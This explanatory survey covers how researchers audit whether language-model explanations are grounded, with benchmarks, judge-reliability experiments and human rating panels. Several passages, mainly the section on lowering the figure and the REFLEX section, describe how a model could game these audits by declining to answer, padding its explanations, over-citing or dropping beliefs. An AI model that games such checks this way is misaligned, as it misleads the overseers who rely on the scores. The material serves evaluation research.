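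How often a model leaves an answer unexplained also depends on the task. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, picked 200 instructions that they thought could benefit from an explanation and had three raters read GPT-4's outputs. On average, the raters found an explanation in 64.3% of the outputs. At least two raters found one for 80 of 92 requests for facts or lists, but for only 11 of 29 classification tasks. An audit that counts every unexplained answer as a failure would therefore score the model much lower on classification, however good the reasons it gives. A missing explanation is not always a fault, since the raters said they would explain their own answer to a friend in only 62.5% of cases on average.

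### Lowering the figure without improving the reasons

A model can reduce its unexplained fraction by declining to answer. If the model in the college example had declined to decide applications 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, all four remaining answers would have enough support and the answer-level share would fall from 60% to 0%, but six students would be left without a decision. An evaluator can guard against this by also reporting the share of all questions that received a supported answer, which stays at 40% whether or not the model declines those six.

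Padding the explanations lowers the claim-level share without giving any decision more support. If the model added one accurate sentence from the rulebook to each of the ten explanations, there would be 25 claims instead of 15, and the unsupported share would drop from 27% to 16%.

Auditors can also check a model's citations. Suppose a student's file has twelve pages and the model cites all twelve for each of its two claims, although each claim rests on a single page. An auditor who checks only whether the cited material supports the claim will pass both, but the reader still has to search the whole file. An auditor who also counts how many of the 24 citations support their claims will find two, or 8%. The two measures can conflict, since a model that cites very little will do well on the second and may do badly on the first.

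A claim can go beyond what its source supports even when the citation is precise and on topic. For example, a statement that most students qualify doesn't support telling a particular student that she does.

### Material that covers part of the question

A model should sometimes decline to answer. If a file contains no income figure, a good explanation includes that fact. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, using three-part questions and reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English score the university requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The material might cover only the first two.

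Mohammadi's test had 30 cases, built from five scenarios with six versions of the material for each. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times. A judge model gave a separate verdict on each part of the response, so each rate had its own denominator. Mohammadi ran the whole test twice, the second time with an added one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something.

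| | Haiku | Haiku, instructed | Llama | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Without the instruction, Haiku handled 46% of all parts badly. This is an average of a very high failure rate on parts the material didn't cover and a much lower rate on the rest, so a test set with fewer gaps in its material would have produced a better score for the same behavior.

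The instruction's effect points to a more basic problem with the first run, where the prompt introduced the text only as reference material. A model could reasonably have started from the text and filled in the rest from its training. The auditor counted only the supplied text as support, but the prompt didn't state this rule. Mohammadi therefore attributes the high rates to the prompt rather than to an inability to keep to the text. The instruction also had a drawback for Llama, which stopped answering some parts that the material covered.

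Most of the unsupported answers that remained after the instruction exaggerated the material. A model answered with a flat "no" when the material said that "many job sites prohibit bots". Another answer stated that the required score is 6.5 when the material said that most programmes require 6.5. These errors are easy to miss because the answers are on topic and nearly supported.

Unsupported additions were also hard to identify for Mohammadi, the one person who tried. Before the judge's instructions had a category for them, Mohammadi's labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts. With the category added, they matched on 18 of a new set of 30. With clearer rules, they matched on 20 of 30 in a third set. Some of the disagreements were the judge's mistakes and some were Mohammadi's.

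The results changed considerably when a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the same responses. With the instruction, it found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, compared with 2% and 8% under the weaker judge. Without the instruction, the share of parts handled properly fell from 54% to 30% for Haiku and from 44% to 32% for Llama, which erased Haiku's lead. The exact rates deserve little weight because one person wrote the cases, the rules and the hand labels, but the difference between judges is harder to dismiss because both scored identical responses.

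Mohammadi also tried RAGAS faithfulness, a widely used score that gives the share of a response's statements that the context supports, which is one minus the claim-level share. The score worked badly here because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. All 20 hand-labelled responses scored below a perfect 1, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. An auditor who uses a claim-level share on incomplete material has to leave out statements about what the material lacks, or the model will score worse for truthfully saying that information is missing.

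### RGDT-Bench

The largest of these audits, by Zhao and colleagues, used 452 cases from four areas: whether a policy applies to someone, what a contract implies, whether the conditions of an administrative rule hold, and whether a basketball transaction complies with the league's rules. For the contract and basketball cases, they prepared three versions of the supporting text. One contained only the relevant passages, another added passages that looked relevant but weren't, and the third placed the relevant passages in a longer document. This produced 904 prompts in total. Six models each answered every prompt 16 times, for 86,784 responses.

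GPT-5.6 Sol then read each chain of thought and listed the rules, judgments and evidence it contained and how it combined them. It had instructions not to fill gaps or correct errors, and it saw neither the reference solution nor the decision that the model had submitted separately. An ordinary program compared this list with the reference solution and ran five checks:

1. Rule use: each judgment relies on the rule passages that the reference requires, or on an accepted alternative.
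2. Condition: the reasoning states every required judgment and gets it right, including "unknown" where the facts leave a condition open.
3. Evidence: the supplied facts support each judgment.
4. Aggregation: the reasoning combines all the required judgments in the way the rules prescribe, and the result matches the decision.
5. Outcome: the decision is correct.

A warrant is complete if the response passes all five checks against the same reference solution. The correct-answer warrant gap is then

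gap = correct responses with incomplete warrants / correct responses with a usable label

This has the same form as the share among correct answers in the college example. A response with a missing claim counts as a failure. The calculation excludes a response only if the program couldn't extract its reasoning, which happened to 0.4% of responses on average and hardly affects the result.

| Model | Gap | Gap without aggregation check | Correct answers | Complete warrants |
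|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 76.7% | 73.6% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 48.8% | 46.6% | 49.1% | 26.1% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 74.4% | 47.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 28.9% | 22.1% | 77.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 24.8% | 17.5% | 87.7% | 66.6% |
| Mean | 40.2% | 35.7% | 69.4% | 45.2% |

The smallest DeepSeek model raises the mean to 40.2%; the other five models average about 33%. More accurate models had smaller gaps, so the leading closed models, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test as answerers, might do better than these six. But even the best of the six gave an incomplete warrant for a quarter of its correct answers. Among all responses, correct or not, 54.8% lacked a complete warrant.

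The gap is measured less precisely than the figure of 86,784 responses suggests. Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of the failures includes 4,187 correct responses with incomplete warrants. That is about what one would expect from the 17,280 responses they set aside for testing, and far too few for the whole collection. The test responses came from only 90 cases, and many are repeated attempts by the same model at the same prompt.

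Of the correct responses with incomplete warrants, 44.5% failed on rule use, 41.6% on aggregation, 33.9% on evidence and 32.3% on conditions. These add up to more than 100% because 35.9% of the responses failed at least two checks. Within the condition check, 391 responses left out a required judgment and 1,237 got one wrong. The wrong judgments are like application 3 in the college example, where the model reached the right decision from a false reason. They are more serious than the omissions, and the overall gap does not show how common they are.

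The aggregation check can reject a valid argument, as in the contract case described earlier, where one contradicted condition was enough. Zhao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap without that check and got 35.7%, but this isn't the unexplained fraction either. The condition check still requires every listed judgment, so a valid refusal based on a single failed condition could still count as incomplete. Application 8, for example, would fail if the reference solution listed both distance and income. The prompts didn't always ask for exhaustive reasoning, so some models lost marks for stopping once they had a sufficient reason. But dropping the aggregation check also removes the penalty for combining judgments wrongly.

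To test the program's labels, reviewers examined 360 responses using the reference solutions. They agreed with the program on 84.2%, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.687 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement ranged from 97.2% on policy cases to 79.6% on administrative rules. It was 100% for the final decisions and 81.5% for aggregation. These figures don't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other. Because the reviewers worked from the reference solutions, they also didn't test whether those solutions demanded too much.

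The program's errors were mostly failures to recognize complete warrants. It labelled as complete only 78.5% of the warrants that the reviewers considered complete, but when it did label a warrant complete, the reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time. The true gap is therefore probably somewhat below 40.2%, even by the benchmark's own standard. The reference solutions are still useful, because without them seventeen existing evaluators did little better than chance at identifying which correct answers had incomplete warrants.

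The share of complete warrants also varied across the three versions of the supporting text. Adding lookalike passages changed it by only about one percentage point, but placing the relevant passages in a longer document reduced it by 6.7 points on average, with a drop in 11 of 12 comparisons. The same model can therefore look better grounded on the same case if someone has already picked out the relevant passages, which is often a large part of the work in practice.

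### The model's own beliefs as support

Some auditors have used the model's own beliefs when they had no file or rulebook. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues did this in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) with REFLEX, a system built around an 11-billion-parameter model. A statement counted as a belief if the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was true.

REFLEX turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and prompts the model for reasons that would imply it. It then prompts the model to judge whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the statement. It repeats this for the reasons themselves and adds the opposite of every statement. The resulting network has more than 350 statements and rules per question on average, and it often contains contradictions. In one example, the model judged it true both that spiders give live birth and that they don't.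 A separate program removes such conflicts by changing the judgments, or dropping the rules, in which the model has the least confidence.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency over rules of the form "if p, then h":

consistency = 1 − (rules where the model believes p but not h / rules where the model believes p)

If the model believes the premises of eight rules but rejects the conclusion of one of those rules, its consistency is 87.5%. On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency to about 96%, from starting values between 85.7% and 88.2%. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

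The answers now followed from a much more orderly set of beliefs, but they were right only about as often as before. In one error, the system believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water, so it concluded that river deltas can always provide fresh water. The model's beliefs fully support this answer, but a geography textbook would not. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and attributed roughly 30% to false beliefs that the system failed to correct. Another 30% or so involved a missing rule, such as the fact that a person can live with one lung.

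A system can also raise its score on this measure by dropping beliefs, much as it could by abstaining, because a rule leaves the denominator when the system stops believing its premises. In the example with eight rules, the system could reach 100% either by accepting the conclusion it had rejected or by giving up one of that rule's premises, which would leave seven rules. Both changes give the same score, but only the first adds any support. An unexplained fraction based on a model's own beliefs therefore measures coherence, and evaluators should label it that way.

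### When one reason is enough

The college's rule requires both conditions for an approval, so one failed condition is enough for a refusal. The auditor therefore can't apply the same test of sufficiency to every explanation. If a refusal gives four reasons and three are unsupported, the fourth might still fully justify it. The claim-level share of unsupported reasons would be 75%, but the answer would count as explained.

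Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, built this asymmetry into a test of how models explain whether a text is toxic. In their view, each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient alone, because one toxic element is enough to do harm. Each reason for calling a text harmless should be necessary, because omitting it leaves a possible harm unexamined. In both cases, the reasons together should be sufficient.

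One audit asked three Llama models and Ministral 8B to judge whether texts from five datasets were toxic and to give reasons. It then showed each model its own reasons and asked whether the model needed more. For toxic verdicts, it also showed the reasons one at a time. For harmless verdicts, it removed one reason and asked whether the rest were enough.

The largest model, Llama 70B, confirmed its full set of reasons in more than 90% of cases on most datasets, but it seldom rated any single reason as sufficient to judge a text toxic. Llama 8B did better on single reasons but was inconsistent in another way. It rated its full set as sufficient for about 40 to 60% of the texts, yet it generated further reasons at least 80% of the time.

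The scores for single reasons need careful reading, since they aren't shares of reasons. The formula is

reason sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I)

where w is 1 if the model accepts the reason as sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it rejects it. C is the model's confidence in that reply, and I is higher if the model goes on to add new reasons that are confident and different from the old ones. For Llama 8B, average confidence was 0.606 and I averaged 0.425. With w = 1, that gives 0.606 × 0.575 = 0.35, close to the model's reported average of 0.363. It would be a mistake to conclude that 36% of its reasons were sufficient.

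Ministral had by far the highest scores for recognizing necessary reasons, but it called almost every set of reasons incomplete, whatever its verdict. Across all five datasets, it accepted its own full set as sufficient only three times. On harmless texts, the right reply after removing a reason is that something is missing, so a model that nearly always gives this reply will score well even if it can't recognize which reasons are necessary.

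The standard itself is also open to question, because it can lower a model's score for reasoning well. A model might list "mentions a religious group" among its reasons for calling a text toxic, then, when asked, correctly reject that reason as insufficient on its own. Mothilal and colleagues had no human labels to separate such cases from real inconsistency. And because each model assesses its own reasons, the test can't show whether any of them are true of the text.

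An auditor can also ignore outside content altogether and ask only whether someone could work out the answer from the reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2025. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the measure tests whether the answer follows from the chain of thought without further non-trivial reasoning, and the researchers checked whether it detects steps they had deliberately removed. This approach suits questions that have no reference solution, and it addresses missing steps directly.

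Such a test would fail numbers 2, 5 and 9 of the ten college applications. It would probably also fail number 4, depending on whether the reader accepts last year's grant as proof of this year's income. The test would therefore fail at most 40% of the applications, compared with 60% in the audit against the files. The audit also failed applications 3 and 6, the two with false reasons. Someone reading the explanation for application 3 would correctly predict a refusal without learning that the student lives 13 km away.

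## Experiments with known errors: can model judges see missing support?

Model judges did much of the reading in these audits, and Mohammadi's two judges gave very different verdicts on identical responses. At least one of them must have been wrong often, but their scores alone can't show which. Researchers can find out by giving a judge explanations whose defects they already know. They can damage a sound explanation on purpose, for example by changing "lives 13 km away" to "lives 3 km away" in one of the college's decisions. Or they can use rules so precise that a program can check each explanation. They can then compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers, without showing the judge the original text or the result of the check.

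### Discrimination and leniency

A judge that rejected every explanation would catch every defective one. Its detection rate, the share of defective explanations it rejects, would be 100%. But so would its false-alarm rate, the share of sound explanations it rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these rates into separate measures of discrimination (d′) and strictness (c):

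d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = ½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge that rejects sound and defective explanations equally often has a d′ of 0. The value of c falls as a judge becomes more likely to accept any explanation.

A judge will miss more defects if it is worse at telling sound explanations from defective ones, or if it is more lenient. Leniency is easier to fix, because raising the pass mark may be enough. A higher pass mark won't help if the judge gives sound and defective explanations the same scores.

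Many judges give a rating instead of a verdict, and the usual measure for these is AUROC. If we draw one sound and one defective explanation at random, AUROC is the chance that the sound one has the higher rating, plus half the chance of a tie. This is the same as the sound explanations' win rate against the defective ones, with ties counted as half. Suppose a judge rates two sound explanations 5 and 4 and two defective ones 5 and 3. The four pairs give two wins, one tie and one loss, so the AUROC is 2.5/4 = 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a point to every rating, on a scale with room for it, would not change the AUROC, so it measures how well a judge separates sound explanations from defective ones, regardless of how lenient the judge is.

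### Altered steps

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 worked solutions to math problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, for example by subtracting a term that should be added. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all now more than a year old.

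In one test, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In a harder test, it read the whole solution and had to give the number of the faulty step or report that there was none. The researchers repeated both tests on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms. The d′ values below are calculated from their published rates using the formula above.

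| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: detection rate | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| One step: d′ | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.66 |
| Whole solution: detection rate | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: d′ | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.81 |
| Whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

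On single steps, DeepSeek caught 12 percentage points more errors than GPT-4.1, but it discriminated no better. It was simply stricter, with a c of 0.54 against −0.13. An evaluator who saw only the detection rates would have picked DeepSeek as the best of the three. (The formula for d′ assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread, so small differences in it mean little.)

All three judges did well on single steps, which is some of the better evidence for using them. They did much worse on whole solutions, wrongly flagging 40 to 55% of flawless ones. This may be partly because a longer text gives more chances for a false alarm. The median solution had 13 steps, and a judge that wrongly flagged 11.4% of good steps, independently of each other, would flag about 79% of flawless solutions of that length at least once. GPT-4.1 did better than that, but an audit that fails an explanation for a single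 flaw is still likely to be unfair to long explanations.

Even when the judges correctly flagged an altered solution, they pointed to the wrong step in 28 to 37% of cases, usually one before the actual error. Errors were harder for o4-mini to catch in steps written mostly in words than in steps full of symbols.

### Missing steps

The same study tested omissions by deleting 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution. The judges then scored how completely the remaining text set out the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.

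With 70% of those steps deleted, the average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, and each judge gave a 3 or 4 to more than half of the solutions. Besides being lenient, the judges ranked the solutions poorly. Their scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.15 to 0.33 for the heaviest deletions, and DeepSeek's correlation for the lightest deletions was almost exactly zero.

GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, using the same scoring guide but with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. At 70% deletion, its average score was 2.95 without this material and 2.17 with it, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33. Access to the reference therefore lowered the average score and changed which solutions the judge rated as more complete.

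It's less clear whether the reference made the scores more accurate, since no person scored the solutions. With the reference, a model may deduct points for a missing step even where any reader could fill the gap. Still, it is hard to trust a completeness score that changes this much when the judge has the reference.

### Incomplete reasons behind correct answers

Zhao and colleagues tested judges on omissions and errors that arose naturally. They gave seventeen evaluators the case, the model's reasoning and its decision, but not the reference solution. Fourteen were language models following written criteria, and three were existing models that output only a score. The researchers compared all the evaluators' scores with the benchmark's labels for complete and incomplete warrants.

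On a collection with equal numbers of complete and incomplete warrants, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an AUROC of 70.2%. But a wrong answer can't have a complete warrant, so a judge can do well by spotting wrong answers and ignoring the reasons. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to predict correctness from the case and the decision, without the reasoning. It scored 67.3% on warrants, higher than eleven of the seventeen evaluators.

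The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 2,720 responses with correct answers, of which 938 had incomplete warrants. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 53.4%. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smallest models tested, scored highest at 57.69%. With seventeen evaluators so close to guessing, the top score is probably partly due to luck.

The evaluators differed far more in how strict they were than in how well they distinguished complete warrants from incomplete ones. At the pass marks the researchers chose on separate data, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete warrants and 89% of the incomplete ones, while the scoring model TRM-8B accepted 58% and 54%. Llama-3.1-70B would therefore report hardly any missing support and TRM-8B a great deal, even though their AUROCs are almost the same, at 55.8% and 54.1%.

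Part of this failure comes from the judges' instructions allowing harmless omissions while the labels counted them as errors. A judge that passed the contract case described earlier would therefore have lost points for following its instructions.

The mismatch doesn't explain all of the judges' misses. In the full test collection, about 30% of the correct responses with incomplete warrants contained a wrong judgment rather than a harmless omission. If the smaller collection had a similar mix, Llama-3.1-70B must have missed nearly two-thirds of these wrong judgments, even if it rejected nothing else. Each judge was run only once, with one set of instructions, so we don't know how much a more precise question would have helped.

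### Asking about the outcome

A separate experiment suggests that the question can matter a great deal. In it, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. When the model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal, it mentioned only the assets. That explanation is grounded in the sense used here, since one failed condition is enough for a refusal. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

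*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) turned seven sets of rules like these into programs, covering software permissions as well as public benefits. A language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program then tested whether any change to those facts could reverse the refusal. In six of the seven systems, when several reasons applied, explanations that cited only one of them almost never passed this test.

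Three judges rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall. The AUROCs measure how well each rating identified the explanations that passed the program's test.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, quality |
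|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 62% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 57% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 56% | 67% | 84% |

The low figures for correctness don't in themselves show that the judges failed. A judge that gave the housing explanation a 5 for true reasons answered that question properly. It is more worrying that the correctness ratings barely separated explanations that named a real cause of the refusal from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 54 to 56%. That distinction is much closer to grounding.

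The outcome question worked far better. GPT-6 Luna could work out how several rules combined, and it noticed reasons that an explanation had left out, as long as the answer to the question depended on them. Its average ratings also put the 20 models in nearly the same order as the program did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But Qwen3.8-27B still judged poorly with this wording, and an evaluator who used it without an exact check could not have known that it was the weak judge.

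The program's test is generous because it passes an explanation if any change to the cited facts would work, even one that isn't suggested in the explanation. Arunkumar also asked three models to say what the person should change, and had the program make exactly those changes. Among the explanations that passed the first test, the advice worked only 59 to 64% of the time. The high AUROCs therefore don't show that the judges could recognise advice that works as written.

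### When the judge reads an explanation

In many evaluations, the judge sees the model's explanation when deciding whether its answer is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how the explanation affects that decision. Each of their 14 judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to misread, and 96 of the proposed answers were wrong.

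| Average of 14 judges | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Explanation written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when an explanation was present. Calculated from the averages, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 when the explanation is written after the answer. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes judge by judge and also found that the average judge became clearly more lenient, while the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero. Explanations that the researchers designed to be persuasive had about the same effect as ordinary ones.

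With explanations, the judges accepted about 70% of wrong answers, up from about 58%. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%, because they also accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. An evaluator who validated a judge only by its accuracy would probably conclude that explanations do no harm.

The judges could answer only 52% of these hard questions on their own, and a judge that can't settle a question may reasonably treat a coherent argument as some evidence. The effect is smaller, but still present, when the judge can check the answer for itself. On 70 easier questions, where the judges' own accuracy was 93%, the persuasive explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

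Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Luna lost this advantage on a second dataset and also became more lenient there.

The main danger for win rates is an uneven comparison. If a system explains its answers and the baseline only states them, a judge of this kind will probably favour the system even if its answers are no better. If both explain, the judge is lenient towards both, and the effect may largely cancel.

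### Length, order and side-by-side judging

Critics often accuse model judges of rewarding length. In the experiment with images, Cai and colleagues checked for this by showing the judges generic text that looked like an explanation but had nothing to do with the particular answer. This made the judges very slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, raising c by 0.95. In this setting, then, extra text didn't make the judges more likely to accept an answer unless it supported that answer. This is reassuring about length, although a judge comparing two texts side by side might behave differently.

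*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether comparing texts side by side makes a judge's biases worse. The test used 319 pairs of answers in which the worse one looked good but failed to do what the user had asked, and 1,131 ordinary pairs. The judge either rated each answer separately or picked one from the pair. In a third, mixed method, it wrote notes on each answer separately before comparing them. The figures show how often the judge agreed with the human verdict.

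| Judge | Misleading pairs: separate / side by side / notes first | Ordinary pairs: separate / side by side / notes first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% / 36% / 54% | 52% / 61% / 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% / 68% / 78% | 62% / 67% / 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% / 78% / 81% | 55% / 68% / 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 86% / 86% | 52% / 69% / 70% |

Judges were less accurate on the misleading pairs when they saw the answers side by side. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right answer only 36% of the time this way, below the 50% expected by chance. But the gap between the two methods shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 points for the strongest. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the large gaps aren't reliable estimates for current ones. The judges were also evaluating general answers rather than explanations.

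On the ordinary pairs, every judge did better when comparing answers side by side than when rating them separately. Some of that advantage may be an artefact, because separate whole-number ratings often tie, and each tie counts as an error if people preferred one of the answers.

The researchers also read the reasoning behind 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway, giving the flaw too little weight next to the answer's more attractive features. An evaluator who cares about grounding may therefore do better to ask about support separately than to rely on an overall preference to reflect it.

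Judging one text at a time also prevents the judge from favouring a text because of its position, but the order of the questions can still affect the ratings. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna each question in a separate prompt, the outcome rating was as good as before, but the AUROC of the quality rating fell from 94% to 89%. In the combined prompt, the outcome question came just before the quality question and apparently improved the quality rating.

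### Changing the judge

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) found that changing the judge left the totals fairly stable but altered the details behind them.

The task gives a model two statements that seem to conflict, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", and asks for an explanation that makes them compatible, such as that Cassie buys it for her colleagues. The judge answers two narrow questions, whether the explanation avoids contradicting the first statement and whether the first statement and the explanation together make the second likely to be true. An explanation succeeds if the answer to both is yes.

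Thirteen models wrote explanations with and without extended reasoning, which gave 26 success rates. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Gemma-4-31B as the judge, only two of these rates moved outside their original 95% confidence intervals. But the new judge was stricter on the first question in all 26 cases, by up to 14 points, and more lenient on the second in 22. The overall rates stayed stable partly because these differences cancelled, which might not happen on another task.

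Even with stable totals, some comparisons flipped. With extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 51% of the time according to Gemma, against 47% for Gemma's own explanations. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 42% and 49%. A paper comparing just these two systems would have reached opposite conclusions depending on its judge. (The judges worked from slightly different sets of 195 and 206 pairs, because each assessed only the pairs that it considered contradictory.)

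Neither judge seemed to favour its own writing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Gemma's explanations success rates of 46% without extended reasoning and 49% with it, slightly higher than the 46% and 47% Gemma gave them. Gemma also gave GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations slightly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the experiment on refused requests, Arunkumar found that leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than half a percentage point, although AUROC wouldn't reveal a judge that raised the scores of all its own texts equally.

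Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges did overrate their own answers. The results may differ because a question with a definite answer leaves less room for a preference about style. Self-preference may still occur in open-ended comparisons.

### Remedies and their measured gains

The evidence so far is strongest for narrow questions. Besides the result for the outcome question, Chan and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on explanations that sounded relevant but didn't resolve the conflict. It accepted about 2% of those written by a model and 6% (3 of 50) of those written by hand. This test included no sound explanations, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate. But the same judge accepted more than 60% of the best models' explanations in the main experiment, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

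Simple instructions help less reliably. Cai and colleagues told ten of their judges to decide conservatively, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with showing the explanations alone. Having the judge answer the question itself first raised it by 13%. With either instruction, the judges still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. But the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 23 percentage points and slightly lowered another's, so an evaluator would have to test it on the judge they plan to use. Having judges write separate notes before a side-by-side comparison also helped some more than others. On the misleading pairs, it improved GPT-3.5 Turbo by 18 points and GPT-4o by less than one.

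Mittal and Arike suggest that combining their three judges could detect more than 98% of the altered steps, since the judges tended to miss different ones, but they didn't test this. If any one judge's rejection were enough, the combined false-alarm rate on single steps would be at least DeepSeek's 29.6% and could be as high as 51.4%. A majority vote would avoid some of those false alarms but would also miss some altered steps that only one judge detected.

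Training a judge to detect missing support has produced a clearer gain. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same responses, one to predict whether the decision was correct and the other to predict whether the warrant was complete. Among correct answers, the version trained on correctness predicted warrant completeness with an AUROC of 58.9%, about the same as the best existing evaluator. The version trained on warrants reached 69.24% and did better in all four areas of the benchmark.

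That is real progress, but the trained judge still makes many errors. At its pass mark, it caught 34% of the incomplete warrants, up from 21% for the version trained on correctness, and wrongly rejected 16% of the complete ones, up from 13%. The test cases were new, but they came from the same four areas, six models and labelling process as the training cases, so some of the gain must come from learning this benchmark's definition of completeness, which the other evaluators had no chance to learn. Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to a different set of rules.

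The practical benefit was also smaller than the AUROC suggests. Each judge chose the best of 16 responses to the same prompt. A random choice had a complete warrant 51.0% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the judge trained on correctness and 60.7% for the judge trained on warrants. A perfect judge would have reached 76.4%, because for the remaining prompts none of the 16 responses had a complete warrant.

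## Small human panels: who the raters are and how far they agree

Few evaluators can test a model judge against planted errors or a reference solution. Most compare the judge's ratings with those of a small group of people, or have the people do all the judging. These panels often have a dozen members or fewer, and sometimes only one.

### Twelve people and 120 explanations

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tested a method for explaining why a fact-checking model is unsure of its verdict. The method finds passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model mention them. Twelve people recruited online each read ten of 40 claims, so each explanation had about three readers. For each claim, they saw two evidence documents, the model's verdict, its stated certainty and three explanations, which they ranked for helpfulness,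 coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality.

Two of the three explanations ranked for each claim came from versions of the new method and one from an ordinary prompt, so random rankings would have given the new method 67% of first places. It took 68% for overall quality and 76% for lack of redundancy. Sun concludes that people consistently preferred its explanations, ranking them first about twice as often as those from the ordinary prompt, but random rankings would also produce that ratio. The average ranks for overall quality are close too, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions and 1.97 for the ordinary prompt. The evidence is somewhat better for lack of redundancy, where the averages were 1.91, 1.83 and 2.05.

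The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone ranks the texts in the same order and 0 if the rankings cancel out. Of the 20 values reported, 16 are below 0.1. Sun attributes these low values to the difficulty of the task. But three people ranking three texts at random would average a W of about 0.33, so the calculation probably pooled rankings of different claims. In that case, the low values mean that no method consistently ranked highest, and they are weak evidence of whether people agreed on any particular claim.

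The participants also could not tell whether an explanation named the real source of the model's uncertainty. Sun measured that with a separate automatic test.

### One reader and 100 explanations

In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) had models check summaries of clinical trials against a reporting standard. A typical question was whether the summary gave the number of participants analysed in each group. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, explained its reasoning before answering and was right 85% of the time. One of the researchers, a PhD student who did not specialise in biomedicine, then read 100 explanations for correct answers and judged 99 of them consistent with the summary, the question and the answer.

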